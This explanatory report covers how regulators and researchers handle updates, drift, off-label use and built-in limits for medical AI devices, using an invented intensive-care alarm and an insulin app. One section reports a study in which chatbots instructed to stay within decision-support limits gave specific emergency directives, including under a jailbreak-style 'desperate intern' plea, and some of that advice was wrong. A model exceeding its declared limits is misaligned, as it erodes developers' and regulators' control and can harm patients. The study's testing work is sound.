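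In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. Each pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another, candidates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version over 50 runs.

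| Rule for approving a candidate | Gradual decline | Alternating gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing updates with the latest version did not prevent sensitivity from ending more than seven points below its starting value. In the second, comparing them with the original version let through about 42 updates, and much of the earlier gain was lost.

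The rule in the last row did well in both simulations. It requires a candidate to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far, so the candidate cannot be much worse than the best of them on any measure. An approval is bad if the version is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version, and the rule sets the strictness of each test to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to at most 0.2. A variant that allows more error after a version has proved clearly superior had almost identical results. The rule and this variant were the only updating policies in the study with a proven limit on bad approvals.

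These policies also delayed improvements. In a simulation where the developer retrained a model on a growing body of data, the model reached a sensitivity of about 95% under every policy that allowed updates. But averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 92% when every update was approved, 84% when candidates had to match the latest version and 82.5% under the error budget. Under the stricter policies, patients would have spent longer with a weaker version while the manufacturer gathered enough evidence to replace it.

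The proven limits also depend on a stable population. When the ranking of versions changed over time, the error-budget rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, whereas keeping the original version would have given 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier guarantees require data from the same distribution throughout. Feng, Emerson and Simon also concluded that none of their automatic policies could control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggested that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic rule.

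### Reusing the same test data

The 40% figure assumes new data for each test. Labelled medical data are expensive, so a manufacturer may want to reuse one test set. The scores then begin to overstate performance, because keeping only the changes that pass favours versions that fit the accidental patterns any test set contains. For example, the patients who became unstable might happen to be slightly taller.

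Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The simulation started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The simulated developer submitted 50 changes, all tested on the same 100 cases, and learned only whether each had passed. After a pass, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction. Without any correction for repeated testing, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs.

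The study scored models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. By the end, the uncorrected tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of possible tests. That number grows quickly because each result can influence what the developer tries next. A sequence of fifteen pass-or-fail tests has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, one for each possible set of earlier results, and few good updates would pass a threshold that strict. Adding random noise to the reported results can also protect the test set, but it generally requires far more data than medical developers have.

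Feng, Pennello and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections. When a version passes, these methods reuse its share of the error allowance for later tests. The most powerful method also has the developer specify an update procedure in advance, and makes approval easier for versions close to what that procedure would have produced. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, where most changes were improvements, this method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two for the simple correction. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, which were used to test models that predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. A manufacturer with a PCCP has already written much of the procedure that the most powerful method requires.

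A manufacturer that replaces its test set with each update avoids this problem but creates another, because a better score may just mean that the new set is easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by FDA scientists, separate the two effects by running the old version on the new data as well. If S(M | D) is the score of model M on dataset D, and v is the number of the update, then

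learning = S(Mᵥ | Dᵥ) − S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ)

potential = S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ₋₁) − S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ)

Learning is the change in score due to the model, and potential is how much harder the new data are for the old version. Suppose the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old version also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero because the update contributed nothing to the rise. A third measure, retention, averages the new version's scores on earlier test sets and gives recent sets more weight. Low retention is a warning if patients like the earlier ones still come to the hospital.

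### Guarantees for an unlimited series of updates

A fixed error rate cannot protect an endless series. As *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a robotics paper, points out, the error rates of the individual tests add up to more than one after finitely many tests, and the overall guarantee then means nothing. Several recent methods avoid this by making each test stricter than the last. If α is the error budget for the system's whole lifetime, test number r can use

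αᵣ = 6α / (π²r²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these rates never add up to more than α. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first update gets an error rate of about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%.

Stricter tests need more data, though the amount grows slowly. Suppose the alarm's manufacturer compares each version with the original, keeps the two-point margin and wants a version as good as the original to have a 90% chance of passing. If each version disagrees with the original on 5.5% of episodes, the first test needs about 1,400 episodes, the tenth 3,100 and the hundredth 4,600. The manufacturer needs new episodes for each test, so the first ten tests use about 25,000 in total.

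Sun and colleagues get around the shortage of data by using simulated data. They studied AI systems that analyse experiments, such as one that decides whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. The limit on the rate of wrong "yes" answers was 5%. A language model proposed ten successive changes to each system. Without validation, the error rate reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other. When each update was validated on new simulated data with a shrinking error budget, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. The guarantee covers a real study only if its data resemble one of the simulated scenarios. Simulating everything that can happen to patients on a ward would be much harder.

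*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) instead reduces the number of cases experts must label. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same live cases, and experts judge only the cases on which the versions differ, because neither can be better where they agree. For two versions of the alarm that disagree on 5.5% of episodes, that is at most 110 cases out of 2,000. If each audit uses fresh data and allows a smaller chance of error than the last, the method limits the chance of wrongly certifying any update in an unlimited series.

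However, Balachandran compares each candidate only with the current version, so ten updates could each be correctly accepted under a two-point tolerance and together lose almost 20 points. The method also requires the operator to choose cases for review without knowing how they turned out. A hospital that reviews a case because a patient was harmed would break this condition. The method's intervals are supposed to miss the true value at most 5% of the time, but in simulations with changing data they missed it 6.4% of the time under gradual drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Using only recent data nearly eliminated the excess misses under gradual drift and reduced the miss rate under sudden bursts to 6.5%.

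An update can also change answers it was never meant to affect. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) have the developer commit before training to a description of the inputs on which decisions may change. After training, they run the old and new versions and count every changed decision outside that region as "leakage". When they trained a language model on medical questions, 9.9% of its answers to other questions changed. Its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no problem, even though 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

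They reduced leakage by also training the new version to reproduce the old version's decisions on unlabelled questions in the same format. Many of these updates could then be certified at 5% leakage with a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled samples. But the limits again add up over a series, so after 20 updates with 5% leakage each, the bound on total change reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

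The certificates work only for outputs that resemble decisions, such as a choice between listed answers. No update passed on open-ended chat. Even without an update, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the model's responses. A manufacturer might therefore be able to certify which conditions set off the hypothetical alarm, but not the one-line explanations its language model writes.

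### When performance changes without an update

A locked alarm can fall below its performance floor after a hospital admits sicker patients, buys different sensors or adopts a drug that slows the heart. Burgon and colleagues note that locking a model prevents untested changes to its behaviour but does not guarantee steady performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes a study of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In simulations of abrupt shifts such as those during the COVID-19 pandemic, retrained models outperformed unchanged ones.

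Drift also weakens the comparison with the original version. Suppose a manufacturer has declared a sensitivity floor of 88%, but the original's sensitivity has fallen to 80% among current patients. A new version at 79% is within the margin and passes, even though both versions are far below the floor. The manufacturer must therefore test each version on current patients against the 88% floor, as well as against earlier versions.

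Measuring the current level requires correct answers, which may take experts weeks to supply. For models that adapt continuously, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a statistical test that uses the model's uncertainty instead of those answers. The test can raise an alert early, but only if the model becomes less certain when it makes more mistakes. It could miss the errors of a model that is confidently wrong about a new kind of patient.

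### When a successful alarm distorts its own data

Suppose 1,000 patients show a pattern that would lead to instability in 500 of them without early treatment. The alarm sounds for all 1,000, nurses act, and 300 of those 500 patients stay stable. The ward then records only 200 episodes after 1,000 alarms. The share of alarms followed by an episode appears to have dropped from 50% to 20%, although the alarm prevented 300 episodes.

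If the manufacturer retrains on these records, the new version will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If it sounds only when the risk is above 30%, it will not warn nurses about them, and the 500 episodes will return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this hazard and calls the practice "naive model replacement". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prediction that a patient will return to hospital leads to follow-up care that prevents the return.

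Good accuracy after release can be just as misleading. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly, those patients may do badly because they didn't get it, and the prediction will look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes cases in which a model stays accurate while its use harms patients. It also notes that when a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign that the model is helping.

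Hospitals can correct for this if they know what would have happened without the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses keeping a group of patients for whom doctors receive no score, so that developers have current data on ordinary care. The ethical difficulty is that some of these patients could be harmed because their doctors had no score. In a hold-out group of 100 patients like those in the example above, 50 would become unstable, including 30 whom the alarm would have spared.

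A hospital can limit the harm by withholding predictions from only a small random share of patients. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes Stanford's software for running models inside medical records, which supports random routing of this kind. If the hospital hides the alarm from 5% of patients, each of them counts as 20 in the estimate of what would happen without the alarm. A smaller share exposes fewer patients to risk but makes the estimate less precise.

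Older data can also help. The review of medical AI degradation cites evidence that retraining on the full history of data is more robust than updating on recent data alone. That history would include patients treated before the alarm was installed.

Repeated retraining may also fail to settle. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard proofs of convergence require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the model's error rises as its weights move away from their best values. An alarm that strongly influences treatment may not meet this condition. Even if retraining settles, the resulting model merely fits the data its own use produces, and another model might serve patients better.

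### How far a floor can be guaranteed

The manufacturer of the invented alarm could defensibly declare at most a 5% chance of ever releasing a version with a sensitivity below 88% among the patients it has described. To support this, it would have to test every version against the fixed 88% limit, with a shrinking error budget and new, correctly labelled episodes that represent the current wards. It would also need a way to identify the episodes that the alarm itself had prevented.

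The declaration applies to each version at the time of its test. If the patients change a month later, the declaration has no statistical support until someone measures performance again. A manufacturer that updates its alarm twice a year can probably collect enough episodes to test each version, but a manufacturer whose alarm adapts to its own ward every night cannot. With nightly updates, the manufacturer could promise how it will test and when it will revert to an earlier version, but it could not guarantee the sensitivity of each night's model.

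## What happens when people use a system beyond its declared purpose?

A performance floor covers only the patients the manufacturer has described. Suppose a hospital buys the invented alarm, which its manufacturer tested on adults in intensive care, and runs it on six-year-olds. Children's hearts normally beat faster than adults', so the alarm might sound constantly. This is off-label use, which means using an authorised product for a purpose, patient group or setting its authorisation does not cover.

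Off-label use of medical products is usually legal in the US. The FDA regulates the companies that make and sell them, and largely leaves doctors free to use them as they judge best. For devices, a federal statute (21 U.S.C. § 396) expressly protects a practitioner's freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition. A manufacturer, however, needs authorisation for each use it offers, and selling a product for other uses can make the product "misbranded", which is a crime. The declared purpose therefore restricts the seller much more than the user.

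### How the FDA infers intended use

The FDA can look beyond a product's label to determine its intended use. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from what they say, how the product is designed or composed, and how they distribute it. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), lists evidence the agency may consider, including directions to sales staff, internal documents, claims the company never made in public, and a product's "well-known uses and abuses". If the alarm's label says "adults only" but its software has a setting for infants' heart rates, the FDA could use the setting as evidence that the manufacturer intends the alarm for infants.

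Some companies and trade groups wanted the FDA to look mainly or only at promotional claims, but the agency refused. In the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), it quoted four Supreme Court justices who pointed out in 2000 that the statute uses "intended" and not "claimed". Those justices were in the minority, and the majority left the question open.

A harder question was whether a manufacturer intends a use merely because it knows about it. The FDA's old regulation required a manufacturer that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it. The FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* notes that this seemed to make companies responsible for any use they knew doctors were making of their products. The FDA proposed removing the provision in 2015, issued a rule in 2017 that never took effect, and removed the provision in August 2021. *A Question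 of Intent* (2021), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that under the current rule the FDA will not conclude that a company intends an off-label use solely because it knows clinicians use the product that way.

If the alarm's manufacturer learns that a third of its alarms are on children's wards, that knowledge alone does not create a new intended use requiring authorisation. But it can help establish one alongside other evidence, such as a sales script written for children's hospitals.

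### Free speech and the Caronia case

The penalties for promoting off-label uses can be large. In July 2012, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to settle allegations that included off-label promotion. Five months later, a federal appeals court made such cases harder to bring.

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. In October 2005, a doctor cooperating with investigators recorded Caronia promoting it for unapproved uses, such as treating fibromyalgia, a chronic pain disorder. Caronia also said that patients as young as fourteen had used the drug, although its label warned that nobody had established its safety in patients under sixteen. In 2008, a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce. The court sentenced him to a year's probation,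 100 hours of community service and a $25 fee.

In December 2012, the Second Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Caronia*. It reasoned that off-label prescribing is lawful and that doctors and academics may discuss it freely, so banning manufacturers from making the same statements restricts speech based on its content and speaker, which the First Amendment rarely permits. The government argued that it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use, but the majority found that prosecutors had told the jury that the promotion was itself the crime. One judge dissented, agreeing with the government.

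The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction on First Amendment Grounds* that the ruling protects only truthful, non-misleading speech, binds courts in only one region, and leaves open whether prosecutors may use promotion as evidence of intended use. The ruling would not protect a company that falsely told hospitals it had tested its alarm on children.

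The FDA's January 2025 guidance describes how companies can share scientific information with clinicians about unapproved uses of products already on the market, including devices. If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. The guidance could not yet be implemented when it was published because the White House budget office still had to approve part of it, according to Mondaq's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Unapproved Uses*. Under this policy, the alarm's manufacturer could send hospitals a scientifically sound study of the alarm in children while still declaring it for use in adults only.

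### How often doctors depart from the label

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford's *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) found that about 21% of US prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label. This is the best-known figure, and the Caronia court cited it. They judged that 73% of the off-label uses had little or no scientific support. The off-label share varied widely between drugs and was 81% for amitriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors often prescribe for pain.

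*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec. About 12% of prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence. After adjustment for other differences, patients had harmful side effects 44% more often with off-label prescriptions than with approved ones. But when strong evidence supported an off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved uses. This suggests that the danger comes mainly from the lack of evidence rather than from off-label use itself.

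Both studies are about drugs, so their percentages do not carry over to AI devices. But they show that even a declared purpose backed by law can be a poor guide to how people use a product.

### Software can record or refuse a use

A drug company cannot tell who swallows a tablet. To identify patients who had side effects from Xyrem, the FDA allowed only one pharmacy in the country to distribute it. Software makes this kind of control much easier. The alarm could log each patient's age, warn the nurse, or refuse to start for a child. Whether users could get round such a block is a separate technical question.

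A manufacturer that keeps such logs will know far more about off-label use than a drug company does. Under the old regulation, it might have preferred not to look, because knowing about an off-label use could oblige it to provide labelling for that use. The 2021 rule largely removes that reason. But it also lets a manufacturer watch an off-label use grow without declaring or testing it, as long as the manufacturer does nothing to encourage it.

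Blocking an undeclared use also restricts doctors more than a label does. A doctor who decides that a large fifteen-year-old is close enough to an adult can ignore a printed age limit, but cannot use software that will not start. The manufacturer would then be making a decision that US law normally leaves to the doctor.

### Children, other hospitals and other equipment

For many AI devices, it is hard to tell whether use in a child is off-label. Craven (2026), in *Study*, reports that Zapotoczny and colleagues examined 952 FDA submissions for AI-enabled devices from 1995 to mid-2024.

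| Age information | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specifically for children | 42 | 4.4% |
| All ages | 102 | 10.7% |
| No age indicated | 565 | 59.3% |

These figures describe labels, not actual use, so they don't measure how many children doctors assess with tools validated on adults. They do show that manufacturers often omit one of the simplest limits to specify. If the alarm's label gave no age range, a hospital would have to check whether the test data included children, and those data may not be public.

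The researchers called for changes to labelling and evidence requirements, and for investment in research on children. In an editorial published with the study, Hunter and colleagues warned that disclosure rules alone could backfire, because manufacturers might write "not indicated for pediatric use" and do no further work. The median review took 162 days for devices labelled specifically for children and 134 days for others, so manufacturers have some reason to leave children out.

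Software can also perform worse when only the hospital changes. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those systems but 0.82 on images from a third. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which suggests that such models can learn features of a site's equipment and patients along with signs of disease.

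A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has at least considered the patient, but a hospital may start using the alarm with unlisted equipment without anyone making a medical decision. If the purchasing department replaces the bedside monitors with another brand and the alarm still accepts their data, every patient on the ward is now outside the declared use.

### Decision support that is not a device

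Some medical software needs no authorisation even when doctors use it exactly as its maker intends. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions.

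| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors | Using a single blood pressure result | Analysing continuous glucose readings |
| It works from medical information of a recognised kind | Using a discharge summary or a treatment guideline | Using genetic data with no established relevance |
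| It supports a health professional's judgement | Listing treatment options for asthma | Giving recommendations to patients |
| The professional can review the basis for its advice | Showing how a patient matches a named guideline | Supporting an urgent decision |

The invented alarm does not qualify, because it analyses continuous readings and calls for urgent action.

The FDA included the last condition because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor with only a few minutes to act is unlikely to check the basis for a suggestion. The agency therefore still oversees software that predicts a heart-related event in the next 24 hours, but not the same software when it predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems. However, the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*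 (2026) that the FDA has still not defined when a decision is "time critical".

In 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance mainly for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Harvard researcher Bill Lotter says that software may now turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, which the previous guidance would have treated as a regulated function. Software that analyses the image itself is still a device. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Developers must make that judgement first, and developers of a language model would have to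 make it for answers they have not yet seen.

These conditions suit a program with a fixed function. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, can meet them in one answer and break them in the next. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document the FDA prepared for its advisers, gives the example of an app that looks up reported interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency would generally not enforce device rules against such an app. A generative version with the same declared purpose might also direct patients to a different combination of herb and drug, which is treatment advice. Similarly, a tool meant to summarise a consultation might add a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. In both examples, the product goes beyond its declared purpose even though the user has followed the instructions.

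### General chatbots and medical advice

The developer of a general chatbot can avoid device regulation by not offering it for medical use. The British regulator, the MHRA, stated in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a language model with only general purposes is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. The same model is likely to become one if a developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims that it can serve them.

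Many people use general chatbots for medicine. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* cites a figure that 72% of physicians reported using AI in practice in 2026, much of it through consumer tools. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses these models for health decisions, although their developers state that the models are not for clinical decision-making. When the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, it had not yet authorised any device that used the technology, according to MedTech Dive. Commercial chatbots remained outside the agency's oversight.

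A disclaimer does not legally settle a product's intended use, since the FDA may also consider its design and well-known uses. But a model designed to answer questions about anything provides little evidence that its developer intends it for medical use in particular, and under the 2021 rule, the developer's knowledge that doctors use it does not by itself establish that intent. The case for regulation is stronger when a chatbot behaves like a specific medical service. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat language models that act like therapists as medical devices, and cite documented harms that include suicides.

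### Instructing a model to stay within the rules

A developer might try to keep a chatbot within the exclusion for decision support by telling it what the exclusion requires. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation. They also told it that it could offer information to support a health professional but must not replace the professional's judgement or give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

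The researchers then asked for advice in five settings: cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. Each conversation began with a question about preventive care, moved to an emergency such as cardiac arrest or opioid overdose, and ended with a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The plea was a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions. They repeated each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each type of request.

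| Request | GPT-4: device-like responses | Llama-3: device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

For preventive care, the table counts only final answers, so it excludes the device-like advice that Llama-3 sometimes began to give and then replaced with a refusal. In emergencies, both models named specific diagnoses and treatments, and the jailbreak was mostly unnecessary.

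The researchers also tried a longer prompt with 48 examples of permitted and prohibited functions from the FDA's guidance at the time, but it did not reliably help. The overall rates for emergencies did not change. With the intern's plea, the rate fell to 68% for GPT-4 but rose to 76% for Llama-3.

Llama-3's 52% comes from only 25 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The study did not try other prompting methods or test the models in a real clinic, and later models may follow such instructions better. A device-like answer may also be the best one. For an opioid overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the overdose. Few people would want it to withhold that advice for regulatory reasons.

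Weissman and colleagues describe all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own list of recommendations. Llama-3 advised aspirin for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. The models went beyond the declared use, and in these cases the advice also seems to have been wrong.

One response would be to stop requiring a narrow purpose. Weissman and colleagues raise the possibility of authorising "generalized" decision support, though they note that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety of such a broad system. The FDA's August 2026 paper considers a similar idea. MedTech Dive reports that the agency proposed a "competency-based assessment", modelled on the exams and supervision that doctors go through, because a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test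 them all. A device authorised this way would have a much wider declared purpose, so fewer uses would be off-label, but there might be less evidence for any one use.

### Foreseeable misuse under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more responsibility on both the developer and the user. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of its intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the manufacturer of an alarm intended only for adults would have to consider that a hospital might move it to a children's ward, and then reduce the risk, perhaps with a warning or an age check. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions.

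This duty is manageable for an alarm, because a manufacturer can list most of the ways a hospital might misuse it, but the list for a language model has no obvious end. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* identifies the same problem in the EU's separate medical device law, which also requires manufacturers to define and estimate risks. A model fine-tuned for one medical task keeps its general capabilities, which do not fit that process.

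Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the system's legal provider. This applies to general-purpose systems too. Suppose a hospital sets up a general chatbot to diagnose its patients. If the result is a medical device that needs independent assessment, the hospital becomes its provider and must handle testing, documentation and risk management. The original developer must cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A general-purpose developer can therefore avoid the duty to cooperate with a sentence in its terms, much as a disclaimer helps it stay outside device law in the US.

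The article also leaves gaps. A hospital that moves the alarm to a children's ward has not made it high-risk, because it already was. The hospital has broken the instructions, but it apparently does not become the provider unless it also modifies the system. It is less clear whether a doctor who asks a chatbot an occasional question has changed its intended purpose, since the Act defines that purpose by the provider's documents. These duties do not apply to patients who ask about their own symptoms, because the Act exempts personal use. The duties for AI in medical devices have been postponed until August 2028, so no one yet knows how strictly authorities will apply them.

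### The case for off-label freedom, and the case against

Authorisations do not cover everyone who needs treatment. Companies have little commercial reason to run trials for rare diseases, or for a new use of an old, cheap drug. In its 2025 guidance, quoted in Lachman Consultants' *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that doctors use products in unapproved ways for patients whose needs may differ from those of the approved population. The FDA has also said that an off-label treatment may be the recognised standard of care. If hospitals could use AI devices only on the groups named in the label, many children would have no such tools.

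Doctors also discover new uses by trying them. Amitriptyline, for example, became a common treatment for nerve pain even though its US approval is for depression. This argument is weaker for learning systems, because the drug stayed the same for decades and experience with it accumulated. A hospital that finds the alarm works well in teenagers has learned about only one version, and the next update may work differently in teenagers even if it passes every test in adults. The change plan doesn't protect those patients either, because it keeps updates within the intended use and tests them only for that use.

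The same freedom lets a company profit from uses beyond the narrow one it declares. The alarm's manufacturer can test on adults, where trials are easier and reviews somewhat shorter, and sell to hospitals that will also use the alarm on children. The manufacturer has kept its promise because the declared detection rate remains true for adults, but the hospital and its patients bear the risk when the alarm is used on anyone else. General chatbots are the extreme case, since people often use them for medical purposes even though their developers declare no medical use.

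A ban on off-label use would remove the benefits along with the harm, and the Quebec results suggest that regulators would do better to focus on uses that lack evidence. Software makes those uses easier to find. The alarm's manufacturer could publish how many patients fell outside the declared age range, wards or equipment, and how well the alarm performed for them. Hospitals could then see what share of actual use the declaration covers, and the manufacturer would know which group to test next. The FDA's intended-use rule does not require the manufacturer to publish this.

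## Can a limit be built into the system?

A printed age limit works only if hospital staff follow it. A manufacturer can try to avoid relying on staff by designing the system so that nobody can use it beyond the limit. This is easy for a pocket calculator, which cannot write a letter no matter what its owner types. It is harder for a learning system, and the difficulty depends largely on how much the learned part controls the final output.

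### An insulin calculator that patients can talk to

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin use by typing or by talking to a conversational agent. The app then tells them how much insulin to take. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

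According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the algorithm for adjusting the dose, and the instructions for high or low blood sugar. The software computes each new dose from these settings and the patient's data. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

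The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes two further safeguards. A single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The clinician's maximum dose is a more important limit than the 20% limit, which applies only to each adjustment. Clinicians can allow an increase as often as every three days for some insulins. Five increases of 20% would take a dose from 20 units to about 50 in roughly two weeks, unless it reached the maximum first.

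Neither of these documents mentions a language model. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that the company announced UpDoc in June 2026 as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model. That conflicts with the earlier point from MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no device using generative AI, and the clearance documents do not resolve the conflict. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc as conversation on the outside with a deterministic protocol on the inside. If that is right, the language model gathers information and passes on instructions, while conventional software calculates the dose.

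This design prevents the language model from calculating a dose by its own method, but it does not prevent every wrong dose. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records a blood sugar of 150, the software will apply the clinician's rules correctly to the wrong number. The agent could also misstate the result. The published documents do not describe how UpDoc checks for either error.

The manufacturer of the hypothetical intensive care alarm could use a similar design. Clinicians could write 40 one-sentence explanations, none of which recommends a drug dose, and the language model could choose one each time the alarm sounds. Anyone could check the limit by reading all 40. The model might still choose the wrong explanation, and it could no longer describe a situation the clinicians had not thought of.

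### What UpDoc may change, and the evidence for it

UpDoc's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of planned change but lists only five, and the company's summary also lists five.

| Category | Examples in the FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | The maximum dose a clinician can set; what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar | No change to clinical decision logic |
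| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins | Additional formulations and their settings |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales | Must stay within the cleared dosing logic |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts | No change to safety-critical tasks |
| Data entry | New glucose monitors; voice commands | No change to the type or quality of data required |

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and must not alter "core clinical decision-making." The new version must pass all its automated tests, and data imported from another source must exactly match values entered by hand. A manufacturer can require a dose calculator to pass every test because each test has one correct answer.

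Requiring deterministic logic does not by itself make a change safe, because a wrong formula can give the same wrong dose every time. Much therefore depends on what counts as core decision-making. Carbohydrate counting adjusts insulin to the content of a meal. That sounds like a new way of deciding a dose, but the company describes this category as an expansion of existing options. Under a PCCP, the company makes that judgement itself when it releases the update.

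The FDA lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" for UpDoc, and the company states that it performed no clinical testing. The agency reports that usability studies showed patients and clinicians could operate the device safely, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the error rates. It also finds the software documentation acceptable without giving test results.

The most important missing figure is how often the agent records the wrong information. Data from the predicate device, d-Nav, can't be used to estimate this because its patients enter information only by keypad. The public can see why the dose calculation should stay within the clinician's limits, but has no measurement of how reliably the agent records the information used in that calculation.

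### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

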